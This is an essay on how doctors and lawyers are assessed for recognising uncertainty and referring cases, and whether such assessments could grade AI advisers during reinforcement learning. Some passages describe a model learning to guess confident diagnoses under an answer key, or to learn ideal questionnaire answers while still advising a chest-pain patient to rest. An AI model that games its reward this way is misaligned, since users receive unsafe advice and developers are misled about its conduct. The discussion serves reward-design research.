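# Uncertainty tolerance and referral in professional training as models for AI reward design

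## What professions ask of trainees who are unsure, and what a reward does to an AI model

In medical education, uncertainty tolerance is how a person responds when they realise they do not know something. Educators in medicine and law expect trainees to notice when a question is beyond them, say so, and pass it on in time, and have long tried to assess whether they do. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a related problem. People ask these models medical and legal questions, the models sometimes get them wrong, and a developer who trains a model by rewarding good responses has to decide what counts as good when the right answer is unclear. Developers could borrow from the professions' assessments, but whether that would work depends on what those assessments measure and how a reward changes a model.

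In a hypothetical case, a nurse asks a first-year doctor at three in the morning to see a 58-year-old man who had a hip replacement two days ago and whose chest has been hurting for twenty minutes. The doctor thinks he has probably strained a muscle getting out of bed, but she knows that a heart attack or a clot in the lung can feel much the same. In a second version of the case, the man is already at home and asks an AI adviser (here, a language model that answers medical, legal or similar professional questions), "My chest hurts. Is it the exercises?"

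Neither the doctor nor the AI adviser can know the cause yet. There are still several good ways to respond to a question under doubt:

- Answer it. This suits the man's other question that night, whether he may have a second pillow.
- Answer and state the doubt: "probably a strain, but I can't rule out a clot", with a word on what would change that view.
- Ask for a missing fact, such as whether he is short of breath.
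- Look it up. The doctor checks the hospital's protocol for chest pain after surgery, and an AI adviser with a search tool can find published guidance.
- Refer. The doctor rings a senior colleague; the AI adviser tells the man whom to see, how soon and why.
- Act at once despite the doubt. The doctor records an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) before she has a diagnosis. The AI adviser, which cannot examine anyone, tells him to call an ambulance now.

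Chest pain like this calls for immediate action and referral together. An AI adviser that asked the man six careful questions before mentioning an ambulance would have done badly, however modest it sounded. Suggesting an ambulance in response to the pillow question would be absurd. No single item on the list is best in every case, so a designer who rewards expressions of doubt regardless of the case will reward some bad advice.

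### What the professional texts require

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. Under its core standards, *Good medical practice*, doctors must "recognise and work within the limits of" their competence and practise only under supervision that fits their role, their training and the task. They must consult colleagues where appropriate, refer a patient when that serves the patient's needs, and prescribe only when they know enough about the patient's health. A doctor who cannot provide safe care by telephone, video or online should offer another route or point the patient to other services. This rule doesn't apply to software, but an AI adviser that works through text likewise cannot provide safe care to a user who reports chest pain.

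The General Medical Council's *Outcomes for provisionally registered doctors with a licence to practise* (2015) applies more specifically to the doctor on the night shift. It requires first-year doctors to show that they recognise their limits and ask senior colleagues for help when necessary. They must also show that they can recognise and manage acutely ill patients under supervision, and the core skills include performing and interpreting an electrocardiogram. So when she asks for help, she must still do the part of the work that she can do. She must also consider what might change her list of possible diagnoses, and make sure that patients and colleagues understand her role and its limitations.

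Students meet these duties before they qualify. The General Medical Council's *Outcomes for graduates* (2018) requires new doctors to acknowledge their limits and seek help, including when they feel that patient safety may be at risk. They must also be able to recognise uncertainty, manage it in diagnosis and treatment, and communicate it "openly and sensitively" to patients and relatives. The GMC treats seeking help as the way new doctors learn to be confident in such situations.

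Recognising a limit and coping with doubt may be separate skills. *Assessment of graduates preparedness for complex clinical decision making* drew on interviews with 67 people across the UK, including doctors in their first two years, supervisors and postgraduate deans. Graduates felt prepared to recognise their own limits and know when to escalate, but preparedness for dealing with uncertainty was mixed. Reports of feeling prepared cannot establish that the graduates escalated the right cases.

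Solicitors in England and Wales have a comparable text, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Statement of solicitor competence*. Part A3 requires them to work within the limits of their competence "and the supervision which they need". This includes disclosing when work is beyond their personal capability, recognising mistakes or difficulties and acting on them, seeking and using feedback and support, and knowing when to seek expert advice. Other parts cover much of the rest of the list above. Solicitors should accurately evaluate their strengths and limitations against the demands of the work (A2), recognise when they need more information (B1), and recognise when a question calls for legal research (B2). Aspiring solicitors sit an examination, the SQE, that tests them against this statement.

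American lawyers have more room to take on work in areas they do not yet know. Rule 1.1 of the American Bar Association (ABA) model rules, which states adopt, often with changes, requires competent representation. *Annotated Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (Bennett, Gunnarsson and Kisicki, 2023) divides competence into knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation. Under the ABA's official comments, a lawyer may enter a wholly novel field "through necessary study", or bring in a lawyer who already knows it. Whether referral or consultation is feasible is one factor in judging competence, and the amount of preparation required depends partly on what is at stake. The comments describe identifying the kind of legal problem a situation involves as perhaps the most fundamental legal skill, and a lawyer who gets this wrong will not know that there is anything to refer.

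The ABA also lets a lawyer help in an emergency without the skill ordinarily required if referral or consultation is impractical, but only as far as is reasonably necessary. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.1 Competence* repeats the ABA's rule. *Alaska R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.1* adds that, when giving emergency help, the lawyer must tell the client how limited the lawyer's knowledge of the field is. An AI adviser could follow Alaska's rule fairly directly by giving urgent advice and stating its own limits in the same message.

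Lawyers can also fail in competence by doing nothing. Bennett and colleagues include a 2021 South Carolina case in which a lawyer failed to file a suit because the lawyer did not know where to file it. In a 2013 Maryland case, a lawyer learned that a court had dismissed the client's case and made what the annotation quotes as a "decision to do nothing promptly", which violated the duty of competence. Both lawyers kept the matter but did not act on it. A score that counts silence as safe by default would not penalize this kind of failure.

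None of these texts gives a threshold. Doctors ask for help "when necessary" and consult "where appropriate"; lawyers in an emergency do what is "reasonably necessary". Regulators can leave this open because a supervisor or a tribunal will look at the particular case. A developer training a model on such norms has to give every response a numerical score, and somebody has to decide how much worse it is to miss a clot than to call an ambulance unnecessarily.

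### Terms for doubt and what people do about it

Lazarus, Gouda-Vossos and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Educational uncertainty stimuli to support health professions educators’ in developing learner uncertainty tolerance*, define *uncertainty tolerance* as how someone responds, in thought, feeling and action, to uncertainty they perceive. People who tolerate uncertainty acknowledge the doubt, act on the information available and adjust as more comes in. Ignoring the doubt or giving up is an intolerant response. For example, a doctor is tolerating uncertainty when she thinks "this might be a clot", feels her stomach turn, and records the tracing anyway. Older work uses the term "tolerance of ambiguity". Hancock, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating the factor structure of the Tolerance of Ambiguity of Medical Students*, explain that they had earlier used "ambiguity" for the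 stimulus and "uncertainty" for the response, but the two literatures overlap heavily.

Under this definition, people must notice their uncertainty before they can tolerate it. A doctor who is certain that a patient's pain is muscular has no uncertainty to tolerate, and may score as calm and decisive while being wrong. Two other terms describe whether confidence corresponds to accuracy.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right. A doctor who calls a hundred diagnoses "70% likely" and is right in about seventy of them is well calibrated. *Discrimination* is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong, or to separate cases that need referral from those that do not. If the same doctor says 70% every time, she has no discrimination, because nobody can tell from her figure which thirty diagnoses are wrong. An AI adviser that is right on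 half of its questions, and states 90% on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one, discriminates perfectly but is terribly calibrated. Anyone who knows the pattern can correct for this by reading 90% as "right" and 80% as "wrong". Relabelling cannot separate the doctor's right diagnoses from her wrong ones, since they all have the same figure, so discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding which cases to refer.

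*Abstention* means declining to answer, as when the AI adviser writes "I don't know what is causing your pain" and stops. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, so abstaining on 20 questions in 100 leaves coverage at 80%. *Referral* means passing a case to someone better placed to handle it, with the reason and the urgency, as when the doctor tells her senior, "New chest pain two days after a hip replacement, possible clot, please come now." Abstention alone does not get the man any help. Over-referral means referring cases unnecessarily, and under-referral means keeping cases that should have been referred.

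### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next fragment of text according to probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The model produces several responses to one question, and a grader, a person or a program, gives each response a number called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, so that responses with higher rewards become more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. The developer repeats this over many questions. Because every response depends on the same parameters, habits that earn reward on some questions tend to spread to others.

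One common method makes each response more or less likely according to its reward minus the average reward of the group. Suppose the man with chest pain had a clot in his lung, and the AI adviser produces four responses to him. An answer key gives 1 for naming the clot and 0 for anything else. A rubric invented for this example gives 2 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 1 for stating that the cause is unknown, and subtracts 3 for unfounded reassurance.

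| Response | Reward from the key | Push | Reward from the rubric | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's a strain, rest for a few days." | 0 | −0.25 | −3 | −3.5 |
| "You have a clot in your lung. Call an ambulance." | 1 | +0.75 | 2 | +1.5 |
| "I can't tell what this is, and it could be dangerous. Call an ambulance now." | 0 | −0.25 | 3 | +2.5 |
| "Are you short of breath?" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

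The answer key discourages honest, urgent advice as strongly as false reassurance. The only response it reinforces is a confident diagnosis that nobody could have justified from the man's message. Over thousands of such questions, the model will tend to name a diagnosis whether or not it has grounds for one, like an exam candidate who loses no marks for guessing. With the same model and the same four responses, the rubric reinforces the honest response instead.

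The three kinds of grader discussed here differ in how much judgement scoring requires. An answer key fixes the correct answer in advance, so a program can easily check a response against it. This suits questions with one right answer but leaves no natural place for "it depends". A written rubric fixes the criteria in advance, but a human or model must still decide whether a response meets them. Graders using a rubric can reward a good referral, but they will also reward the same words in a case that never needed a referral, unless the rubric's author anticipated that. A human or model judge reads the whole response and either gives an overall score or picks the better of two responses. The judge can therefore consider things nobody wrote down, such as whether a warning came early enough in the message, but a confident or humble tone may sway the score. Human judges are also slow and expensive,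 which is the main reason for using models instead. In practice these types overlap, since developers often give a model judge a rubric.

### The proposal, and what would count for or against it

Each grader has a counterpart in professional education. The General Medical Council accepts written and clinical examinations, workplace-based assessments and self-assessment, among other things, as evidence that students are meeting its outcomes. A multiple-choice paper has an answer key, an examiner at a clinical station may use a checklist, and a ward supervisor uses judgement. The proposal under test is that assessments that make trainees better at handling doubt might also be used to grade an AI adviser.

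An assessment can make trainees better because its score is accurate, or because of something that accompanies the score, such as a conversation with a supervisor afterwards or the expectation of a test. A reward carries over only the score. An assessment that reliably sorted good referrals from bad ones could therefore be useful to a developer even if it taught students nothing, since the model would learn from the scores during training. If an assessment improved students through discussion but its marks were mostly noise, it would make a poor reward. Evidence that trainees improved is helpful but not sufficient, and a developer also needs to know what each scheme's score measured.

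The proposal would have good support if scores predicted what trainees later do with real cases, especially which ones they refer. A mathematical argument would also count. If a marking scheme gives the best expected mark for reporting doubt honestly, anything that learns from the marks has that incentive, though a particular model may still fail to learn it. The most direct evidence would be a model that, after training on such a scheme, is tested on questions it has never seen and refers more of those it should, without answering far fewer overall or referring more that it should have answered.

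The proposal would be weaker if studies found that the assessments change only what trainees say about themselves, or that scores rise as candidates pick up the expected phrases. It would also be weaker if the benefit depended on things that a trainee has and a reward does not supply, such as a reputation on the ward or a supervisor who knows their work. There is also little reason to borrow an examination if a developer can get the same behaviour from a short rubric written in an afternoon.

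## Whether to measure attitudes to uncertainty or what people do about it

A questionnaire would be the easiest assessment for a developer to borrow. Researchers have written several about uncertainty tolerance since the early 1960s. Most take a few minutes and require no judgement to mark. A developer could put the same questions to an AI adviser and reward it for a good score. That would only make sense if people with good scores also treat patients and clients better, and the evidence for this is weak.

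### The main questionnaires

Gerrity and colleagues published the Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty scale, one of the most established for doctors, in 1990 and revised it in 1995. Doctors rate 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and their answers add up to four scores. Higher scores mean more difficulty with uncertainty. Zybarth, Inhestern and Bergelt (2025), in *Psychometric re-evaluation of the German version of the Physicians’ Reaction to Uncertainty Scale*, gave the scale to 136 doctors in Germany, whose average scores appear in the table.

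| Subscale | Statements | Possible score | German average | Sample statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety due to uncertainty | 5 | 5–30 | 16.6 | Being unsure of a diagnosis tends to make me anxious |
| Concern about bad outcomes | 3 | 3–18 | 8.8 | I'm afraid of getting the blame for what I don't know |
| Reluctance to disclose uncertainty to patients | 5 | 5–30 | 12.3 | Patients would trust me less if I told them all my doubts |
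| Reluctance to disclose mistakes to physicians | 2 | 2–12 | 3.9 | I hardly ever tell colleagues about a diagnosis I missed |

Suppose the first-year doctor who saw the man with chest pain fills this in. On the anxiety subscale she answers 5, 4, 5 and 4 to the four statements about feeling uneasy, and 2 to one about being comfortable with uncertainty. Agreeing with that last statement indicates less anxiety, so the scorer subtracts her answer from 7 and counts it as 5. Her anxiety score is 23, well above the German average. She strongly favours telling patients about her doubts, so she scores only 8 for reluctance to disclose them. A calm colleague who hides his doubts might score 8 for anxiety and 23 for reluctance. Both doctors have a total of 31 on the two subscales, so the total doesn't show which of them is anxious and which hides doubts from patients.

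*Tolerance of ambiguity and psychological well‐being in medical training* (Hancock and Mattick, 2019) reviewed a study of 50 paediatric residents that combined subscales for anxiety, concern about bad outcomes and reluctance to tell patients about uncertainty into a single score for "stress from uncertainty".

Tolerance for Ambiguity is an older scale. The psychologist Budner published the original 16 statements in 1962, and later researchers shortened or reworded them for medicine. Wegwarth, Pfoch and colleagues (2025) used a four-statement version in *Tolerance for uncertainty and medical students' specialty choices*. For one statement, students rate how much they would prefer the clear-cut work of a surgeon or radiologist to the uncertainties of a psychiatrist, and agreement counts as low tolerance.

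Hancock, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Medical student and junior doctors’ tolerance of ambiguity*, used a literature review and expert advice to write the 29-item TAMSAD scale (Tolerance of Ambiguity in Medical Students and Doctors). They sent it to 411 students and 75 junior doctors in Exeter, of whom 64% replied. They reported a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.80, which many researchers would consider good. Alpha is higher when people who score high on one item also score high on the others, but it also rises with the number of items. By the standard formula, 29 items reach 0.80 with an average correlation between items of only about 0.12. The five anxiety items in the German study reached 0.87, which takes an average correlation of about 0.57. The TAMSAD items may therefore be only loosely related. Even a high alpha would not show that high scorers make better decisions.

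### What low tolerance predicts

Much of the research on these scores concerns doctors' own well-being. Hancock and Mattick found 11 studies covering 15,353 students and doctors. In all 11, people with lower tolerance had more stress, burnout or symptoms of poor mental health on at least one measure. Most of the participants (13,314) were new medical students in a single American study. In that study, the quarter who reported the most stress averaged 23.3 on Tolerance for Ambiguity and the quarter who reported the least averaged 27.1, a medium-sized difference. Some of the smaller studies found stronger links. Among 193 American emergency physicians, those with high concern about bad outcomes had about six times the odds of burnout.

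Ten of the 11 studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether intolerance of uncertainty leads to burnout or burnout makes doctors less tolerant. The other study followed 47 final-year students for six months and measured how positively they interpreted ambiguous scenarios. All of the studies relied on self-report, and someone who reports anxiety on one form will probably report it on the next. Burnout had no apparent link to reluctance to disclose uncertainty among the emergency physicians. The two were linked among 128 Australian trainees in general practice, but concern about bad outcomes was not significantly associated with burnout in that group. The studies' average quality score was 9.2 out of 18.

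A developer needs to know whether tolerant doctors make better decisions, so even a solid link between tolerance and burnout would be of little use. Begin, Hidrue and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty With Variations in Resource Use*, found that doctors with low tolerance ordered fewer of several common tests, the opposite of what is usually expected. They grouped 217 primary care physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital by their response to one statement adapted from Gerrity's scale, about finding uncertainty in patient care disconcerting, and compared billing records for 117,644 patients. The 62 doctors with low tolerance ordered a complete blood count for 25.0% of their patients, and the 96 with high tolerance did so for 34.7%. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the low-tolerance doctors' odds of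 ordering a test were about a third lower than the high-tolerance doctors' for blood counts and thyroid tests, and roughly a quarter lower for liver tests and basic metabolic panels. The two groups did not differ significantly in lipid tests, expensive scans or visits to specialists.

Begin and colleagues suggest that doctors with a low tolerance of uncertainty may settle on a diagnosis too early, and so see less need for tests. Patient age could also explain the lower rate of testing, since these doctors had younger patients (58% under 50, against 46%), who probably need fewer blood tests. The methods section mentions adjusting for age, but age is not listed among the variables in the models for test ordering.

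Begin and colleagues also cite two emergency-department studies, from 2009 and 2010, as evidence that doctors who tolerate uncertainty less well order more tests, and suggest that the setting may explain the conflicting findings. But *Is emergency doctors’ tolerance of clinical uncertainty on a novel measure associated with…* (Budworth, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lists the 2009 study, on imaging for abdominal pain, among research that found no significant link, so the earlier evidence is less clear than Begin and colleagues imply.

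Budworth and colleagues then looked for such a link in five emergency departments in Yorkshire. They expanded Gerrity's scale to 34 statements and matched the scores of 39 doctors to the records of 384 patients with chest pain, abdominal pain, back pain, headache or vomiting. The table gives their estimates for each extra point of tolerance on a five-point scale, adjusted for patients' health, doctors' experience and other factors. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with more tolerant doctors.

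| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor ordered any test | 0.74 | 0.40–1.36 |
| Doctor ordered any treatment | 0.93 | 0.55–1.59 |
| Patient came back within 30 days | 0.97 | 0.46–2.04 |
| Hospital admitted the patient on return | 0.82 | 0.28–2.35 |

None of these is significant, and neither is the estimated 7% fall in costs. The intervals are so wide that each extra point of tolerance might cut the odds of readmission by about 70% or more than double them. The researchers had aimed to recruit 50 doctors and 500 patients. Doctors also differed little from one another on most outcomes, perhaps because emergency departments follow protocols, so there was little variation for any personal trait to explain.

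More tolerant doctors did order fewer electrocardiograms, but this was one of several comparisons of single tests and may be chance. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because 42% of the patients had chest pain and an electrocardiogram would have been right for some of them. Neither Begin's team nor Budworth's judged whether each patient needed the tests, so a developer couldn't have learned which doctors to imitate even from a clear trend in either direction.

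### Problems with the scores

Stephens, Lazarus and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying validity evidence for uncertainty tolerance scales*, reviewed the evidence behind the four most cited scales: the 1990 and 1995 versions of Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty, Tolerance for Ambiguity, and TAMSAD. They looked for five kinds of evidence: on the content of the items, how people arrive at their answers, how the items fit together, how scores relate to other variables, and what happens when someone uses the scores. Most of the evidence they found was on how the items fit together and how scores relate to other variables. They found none on how people arrive at their answers or on the consequences of using the scores, and they advise against using the scales outside research, for example in high-stakes decisions.

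Using the score as a reward would be an extreme case of high-stakes use, because training changes the model in whatever ways raise the score. A developer would most need the two kinds of evidence that are missing.

Wegwarth and colleagues tested one of the best-known claims in this literature, that students who tolerate uncertainty choose fields like psychiatry or internal medicine and those who don't become surgeons. Partly because of this claim, some people have proposed selecting medical students by their tolerance. The team surveyed 563 final-year students from 34 German medical schools with three instruments: Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty, the four-statement Tolerance for Ambiguity, and a set of scenarios in which students rate how much a doubtful diagnosis would worry them. Intended specialty explained between 0.3% and 1.5% of the variation in scores when the team left out a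 Tolerance for Ambiguity statement comparing surgeons with psychiatrists. With that statement included, specialty explained 8.1% of the variation on Tolerance for Ambiguity. It explained 26.6% on the statement alone, where future surgeons expressed a preference for surgery. A year later, the results were much the same for the actual specialty choices of the 263 students who replied again.

The three instruments also agreed poorly with each other. Scores on Tolerance for Ambiguity and Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty correlated at 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The scenarios and Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty correlated more strongly, at 0.56. A developer who rewarded "uncertainty tolerance" would get a different target depending on which questionnaire they used.

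A person can also feel bad about uncertainty but handle it well. *New horizons* (Lazarus, Farlie and Karim, 2025) describes a medical student whose patient has fatigue, fever and joint pain. The range of possible causes makes the student anxious, but the student takes a history, recommends suitable tests, consults colleagues and feels confident about the next steps. Most existing scales focus on emotion, so the student would probably lose points for the anxiety and gain few for handling the case well. Adding the items into a total score also assumes that they are all equally informative about the same thing.

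Lazarus and colleagues recommend analysing questionnaires with latent-trait models rather than giving questionnaires up. These models estimate how likely a person with a given level of tolerance is to give each answer, and they allow for differences in how hard the items are to agree with and how well the items distinguish between people. This would probably produce better scales for research, but it would not help much with a reward, because the data would still be people's reports about themselves.

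It is unclear whether teaching raises the scores. In Exeter, Hancock and colleagues found that doctors in their second year after qualifying scored about five points higher on TAMSAD than students in the first, third and fourth years. But the study compared different people at one time, so the gap could reflect experience, maturity or who stays in medicine. Budworth and colleagues knew of no trials of interventions to raise doctors' tolerance.

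### Law students and a motorcycle accident

The strongest case for an attitude questionnaire comes from law. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tested whether a student's need for cognitive closure, the preference for any answer over ambiguity, predicts biased advice. Their questionnaire has 42 statements, rated from 1 to 6, about things like disliking questions with many possible answers or going back to familiar restaurants.

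The 468 participants came from twelve American law schools. After the questionnaire, they all read the same 27-page file about a motorcyclist seeking $150,000 from a driver who had hit him from behind. The driver had been drinking earlier that day, but the evidence conflicted on whether he was impaired. The motorcyclist may have been careless too, and his claim for pain and suffering looked inflated. A computer randomly assigned each student to act as the lawyer for one side. It also gave half of them a warning about partisan bias and instructions to list the weaknesses of their own case.

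Everyone then predicted what the judge would award and said what settlement would be fair regardless of the award. The students whose predictions came closest could win gift cards worth $50 or $100. Since both sides had identical files, any systematic difference between their answers must come from their role. The table shows how much higher the average answers were among the motorcyclist's lawyers than among the driver's.

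| | Without the prompt | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses removed the bias from the students' predictions but barely changed their sense of fairness. The predictions had less bias to begin with, since the $8,172 gap was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Still, the prompt's effects on the two answers differed significantly (p = 0.021). Stark and Milyavsky suspect that thinking of counterarguments helps with factual predictions, and that fairness might need a different exercise, such as describing the dispute from the opponent's side.

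Students with a higher need for closure were more biased. One extra point on the six-point scale widened the gap between the two sides by about $14,000, averaged over both questions. A more typical difference of 0.42 points (one standard deviation) would widen it by about $6,000. Only the 14% of students with the highest scores showed a reliable bias in predicting the award, but all except the 11% with the lowest scores showed one in judging fairness.

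The researchers had expected students with a high need for closure to resist the prompt. They found no sign of this, though the study may have been too small to detect it. The questionnaire predicted who would give biased advice, but a short instruction corrected the students' predictions whether or not they liked ambiguity.

The students worked unsupervised and had no real client. The researchers dropped seven people who had received the prompt but listed no weaknesses, which may have slightly exaggerated its effect. In an earlier experiment with business students, a similar prompt cut the gap in predicted awards from over $20,000 to under $5,000, but researchers who tried the idea with practising lawyers on real cases could not reproduce the benefit.

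For reward design, the fairness result matters more than the improved predictions. Most students listed sensible weaknesses, and some listed four or five, but their views on a fair settlement stayed as one-sided as those of students who had listed none. A grader who gave marks for the list would have rewarded students for seeming open-minded even though their settlement figures were still partisan.

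### Rewarding conduct on cases

Training can change an AI adviser's questionnaire answers without changing much else. The best possible answer is 1 for eleven of the 15 statements in Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty and 6 for the other four, which are worded in the opposite direction. A model rewarded for its score could learn those answers quickly and still tell the man with chest pain to rest. Some of the openness in its answers might spread to its advice, because the same parameters produce both, but the reward would not depend on that. The developer would have to test the model on cases to find out whether it had, so they might as well reward its conduct on those cases.

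Human answers have a milder version of this problem. The German doctors averaged about 2 out of 6 on the two statements about hiding mistakes from colleagues. They may be that open, or they may know which answers are expected of a good doctor.

An AI adviser's conduct is also mostly text, but the right text depends on the case, whereas a questionnaire has the same best answers every time. If the developer mixes questions about chest pain with questions about pillows, and the grader can tell them apart, no fixed phrase can score well on all of them.

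The questionnaires may still be useful as a source of test cases. A statement about sharing doubts with patients can be turned into a case where the user's symptoms have several plausible causes, and the grader checks whether the adviser says the cause is uncertain. A statement about admitting mistakes can be turned into a conversation where the adviser gave a wrong dose two messages ago and the user asks a follow-up question. The anxiety statements can be dropped, because a user with chest pain needs good advice whether or not the adviser reports feeling uneasy.

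Developers could also borrow the design of the law experiment. They could give an AI adviser the same file twice, once as each side's lawyer, and penalize it according to the gap between its two valuations. This measures bias even when nobody knows what the case is worth. A model could close the gap by giving the same figure for every case, so developers would also need some cases with known awards.

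## Checking whether doctors, lawyers and AI models know when they are wrong

Doctors, lawyers and AI advisers can only act on doubts they notice. To find out whether people notice their mistakes, researchers ask them questions with known answers, have them say how confident they are in each response, and compare that confidence with whether they were right. Developers can test an AI adviser the same way, on thousands of questions at a time.

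### Measures of calibration and discrimination

Suppose two AI advisers, A and B, answer the same 100 medical questions. Each states 90% confidence in 40 answers, 70% in 30 and 50% in 30, and each gets 72 right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | A: right | A: gap | B: right | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 30 (75%) | 15 points too confident | 36 (90%) | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 | 21 (70%) | 0 |
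| 50% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 20 points too doubtful | 15 (50%) | 0 |
| Average 72% | 100 | 72 (72%) | 0 | 72 (72%) | 0 |

B's accuracy matches its stated confidence in every band. A's average confidence also matches its overall accuracy, but only because its overconfidence in one band cancels out its underconfidence in another. To prevent gaps from cancelling out, researchers often average their sizes regardless of direction, weighting each band by its number of answers. This measure, called expected calibration error, is 12 points for A and zero for B.

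An adviser that gave 72% for every answer would also have an expected calibration error of zero, despite having no discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An adviser that always separates right answers from wrong ones scores 1, and one that cannot separate them at all, such as the adviser that always gives 72%, scores 0.5. A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.72. B is well short of 1 because it has wrong answers in every band.

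If each adviser sent its 30 least confident answers to a doctor for checking, the doctor would find 15 of B's 28 mistakes but only 9 of A's. The doctor would find about 8 mistakes by checking 30 answers at random.

Research on doctors often doesn't make this comparison. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, found 77 studies in which clinicians or students gave their confidence in a diagnosis. Twenty did not measure accuracy, mostly because nobody knew the true diagnosis, and another 24 measured it but did not analyse how well it matched confidence. Of the 33 that analysed the match, 13 calculated the difference between confidence and accuracy, 11 compared confidence in right and wrong diagnoses, and 13 used correlation or regression (some used more than one method). Researchers who calculated only the overall difference would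 not be able to tell A from B.

### Doctors' judgements of themselves and their diagnoses

*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an examination, a simulated patient or an audit of their records. The two were positively related in seven of the 20 comparisons in these studies. In the other 13, the relationship was weak, absent or inverse. Several studies found that self-ratings were least accurate among the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones.

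In one of the studies, 62 American residents (doctors in specialist training) rated their ability to appraise research and then appraised a journal article. Their ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in their scores (a correlation of 0.15). In another, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine. When they explained the terms to an interviewer who had not seen the ratings, they rarely did as well as they had rated themselves and never did better.

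The outside measures had problems too. In one study, surgeons and residents disagreed about how well the surgeons taught, but the residents were not necessarily right. Davis and colleagues also left out studies of what doctors believed about their patients' condition, so their review is mostly about whether doctors know how good they are rather than whether they know when a particular diagnosis is doubtful.

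In *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) tested the second of these. They recruited 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty physicians at three academic medical centres, and gave each nine difficult cases from a set of 36. Participants listed possible diagnoses for each case, and an answer was counted as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere on the list. They measured confidence by how likely participants were to seek help, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to referral.

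*You think the diagnosis is correct*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports that confidence matched correctness in 64% of cases for faculty, 63% for residents and 78% for students. Students probably scored higher because they got most of these cases wrong and rarely felt confident, not because they knew their limits best. Someone who got 78% of the cases wrong and was never confident would also score 78%, even with no ability to tell good diagnoses from bad ones. When confidence and correctness did not match, participants more often doubted a correct diagnosis than trusted a wrong one, so many of the mismatches would have led to an unnecessary request for help.

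Overconfidence was a much bigger problem in a 2013 experiment that Meyer and Singh discuss in *Bold and Wrong*, from the medical malpractice insurer CRICO. They gave 118 American internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence only fell from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If 7.2 out of 10 is read as 72% confidence, the internists were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

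Before they saw the definitive test results, the internists could ask for more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference materials. More confident doctors asked for fewer tests. On the harder cases, doctors asked for reference materials more often but mostly did not seek more tests or consultations, even though they missed nearly every diagnosis and needed far more help than they asked for.

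Part of this result comes from the choice of cases. Some cases are hard because the findings conflict, and a doctor can see that. Others look like a common illness but turn out to be something else, and a doctor will stay confident about those until it is too late. The experiment had only two hard cases, so it cannot show how doctors do on the usual mix. But Aiyer and colleagues found other studies in which confidence also stayed fairly constant as cases became harder, as well as examples of underconfidence, particularly among trainees.

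In the studies reviewed, more experience did not reliably improve calibration, but feedback during a training period did. This is encouraging for reward design because a reward is a form of feedback on every answer. Evidence that doubt leads doctors to get help is less consistent. In one study, hospital doctors with lower confidence ordered more tests, but another study linked higher confidence to more referrals to specialists. A developer who trains an AI adviser to recognise when it is uncertain will still have to check that it refers the right cases.

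### Lawyers' predictions and rejected settlements

Lawyers' predictions about cases can be checked against what the courts eventually decide. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), among others, found that litigators were more confident than accurate when they predicted trial outcomes. Stark and Milyavsky summarise this research, and their own experiment linked a dislike of ambiguity to biased advice.

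In 2008, Kiser and colleagues published a study of about 2,000 civil cases in California that had gone to trial after settlement talks failed. They counted an error whenever one side rejected an offer better than its result at trial. Plaintiffs made this error in 61% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made it in 24%, but their errors cost an average of $1.14 million. Neither a lawyer's years of experience nor the ranking of their law school affected the error rates.

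These figures do not directly show how overconfident the lawyers were. Suppose a claimant has a 60% chance of winning $250,000 at trial and turns down $100,000. Going to trial is worth $150,000 on average, before legal fees, so the refusal is reasonable, but the study would count it as an error 40% of the time. Clients can also reject offers against their lawyers' advice. The study only covered disputes that reached trial, so it left out everyone who judged an offer correctly and accepted it. Comparing lawyers' own predictions with verdicts avoids most of these problems.

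The costs are still useful for designing a score. Multiplying each side's error rate by its average cost per error gives a loss of roughly $26,000 per case for plaintiffs and $274,000 for defendants. A grader that only counted errors would rate the defendants' decisions higher, even though they lost about ten times as much money.

Paying people to be accurate may not help much, but the failure of a one-off payment is weak evidence against using a reward to train AI models. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students played prosecutors or defence lawyers and could earn €100 for correctly predicting the court's ruling. The money did not reduce their bias towards their own side. However, the students had a single case and nobody corrected them along the way, whereas a model in training gets a score after each of many thousands of answers.

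### Self-assessment and self-monitoring

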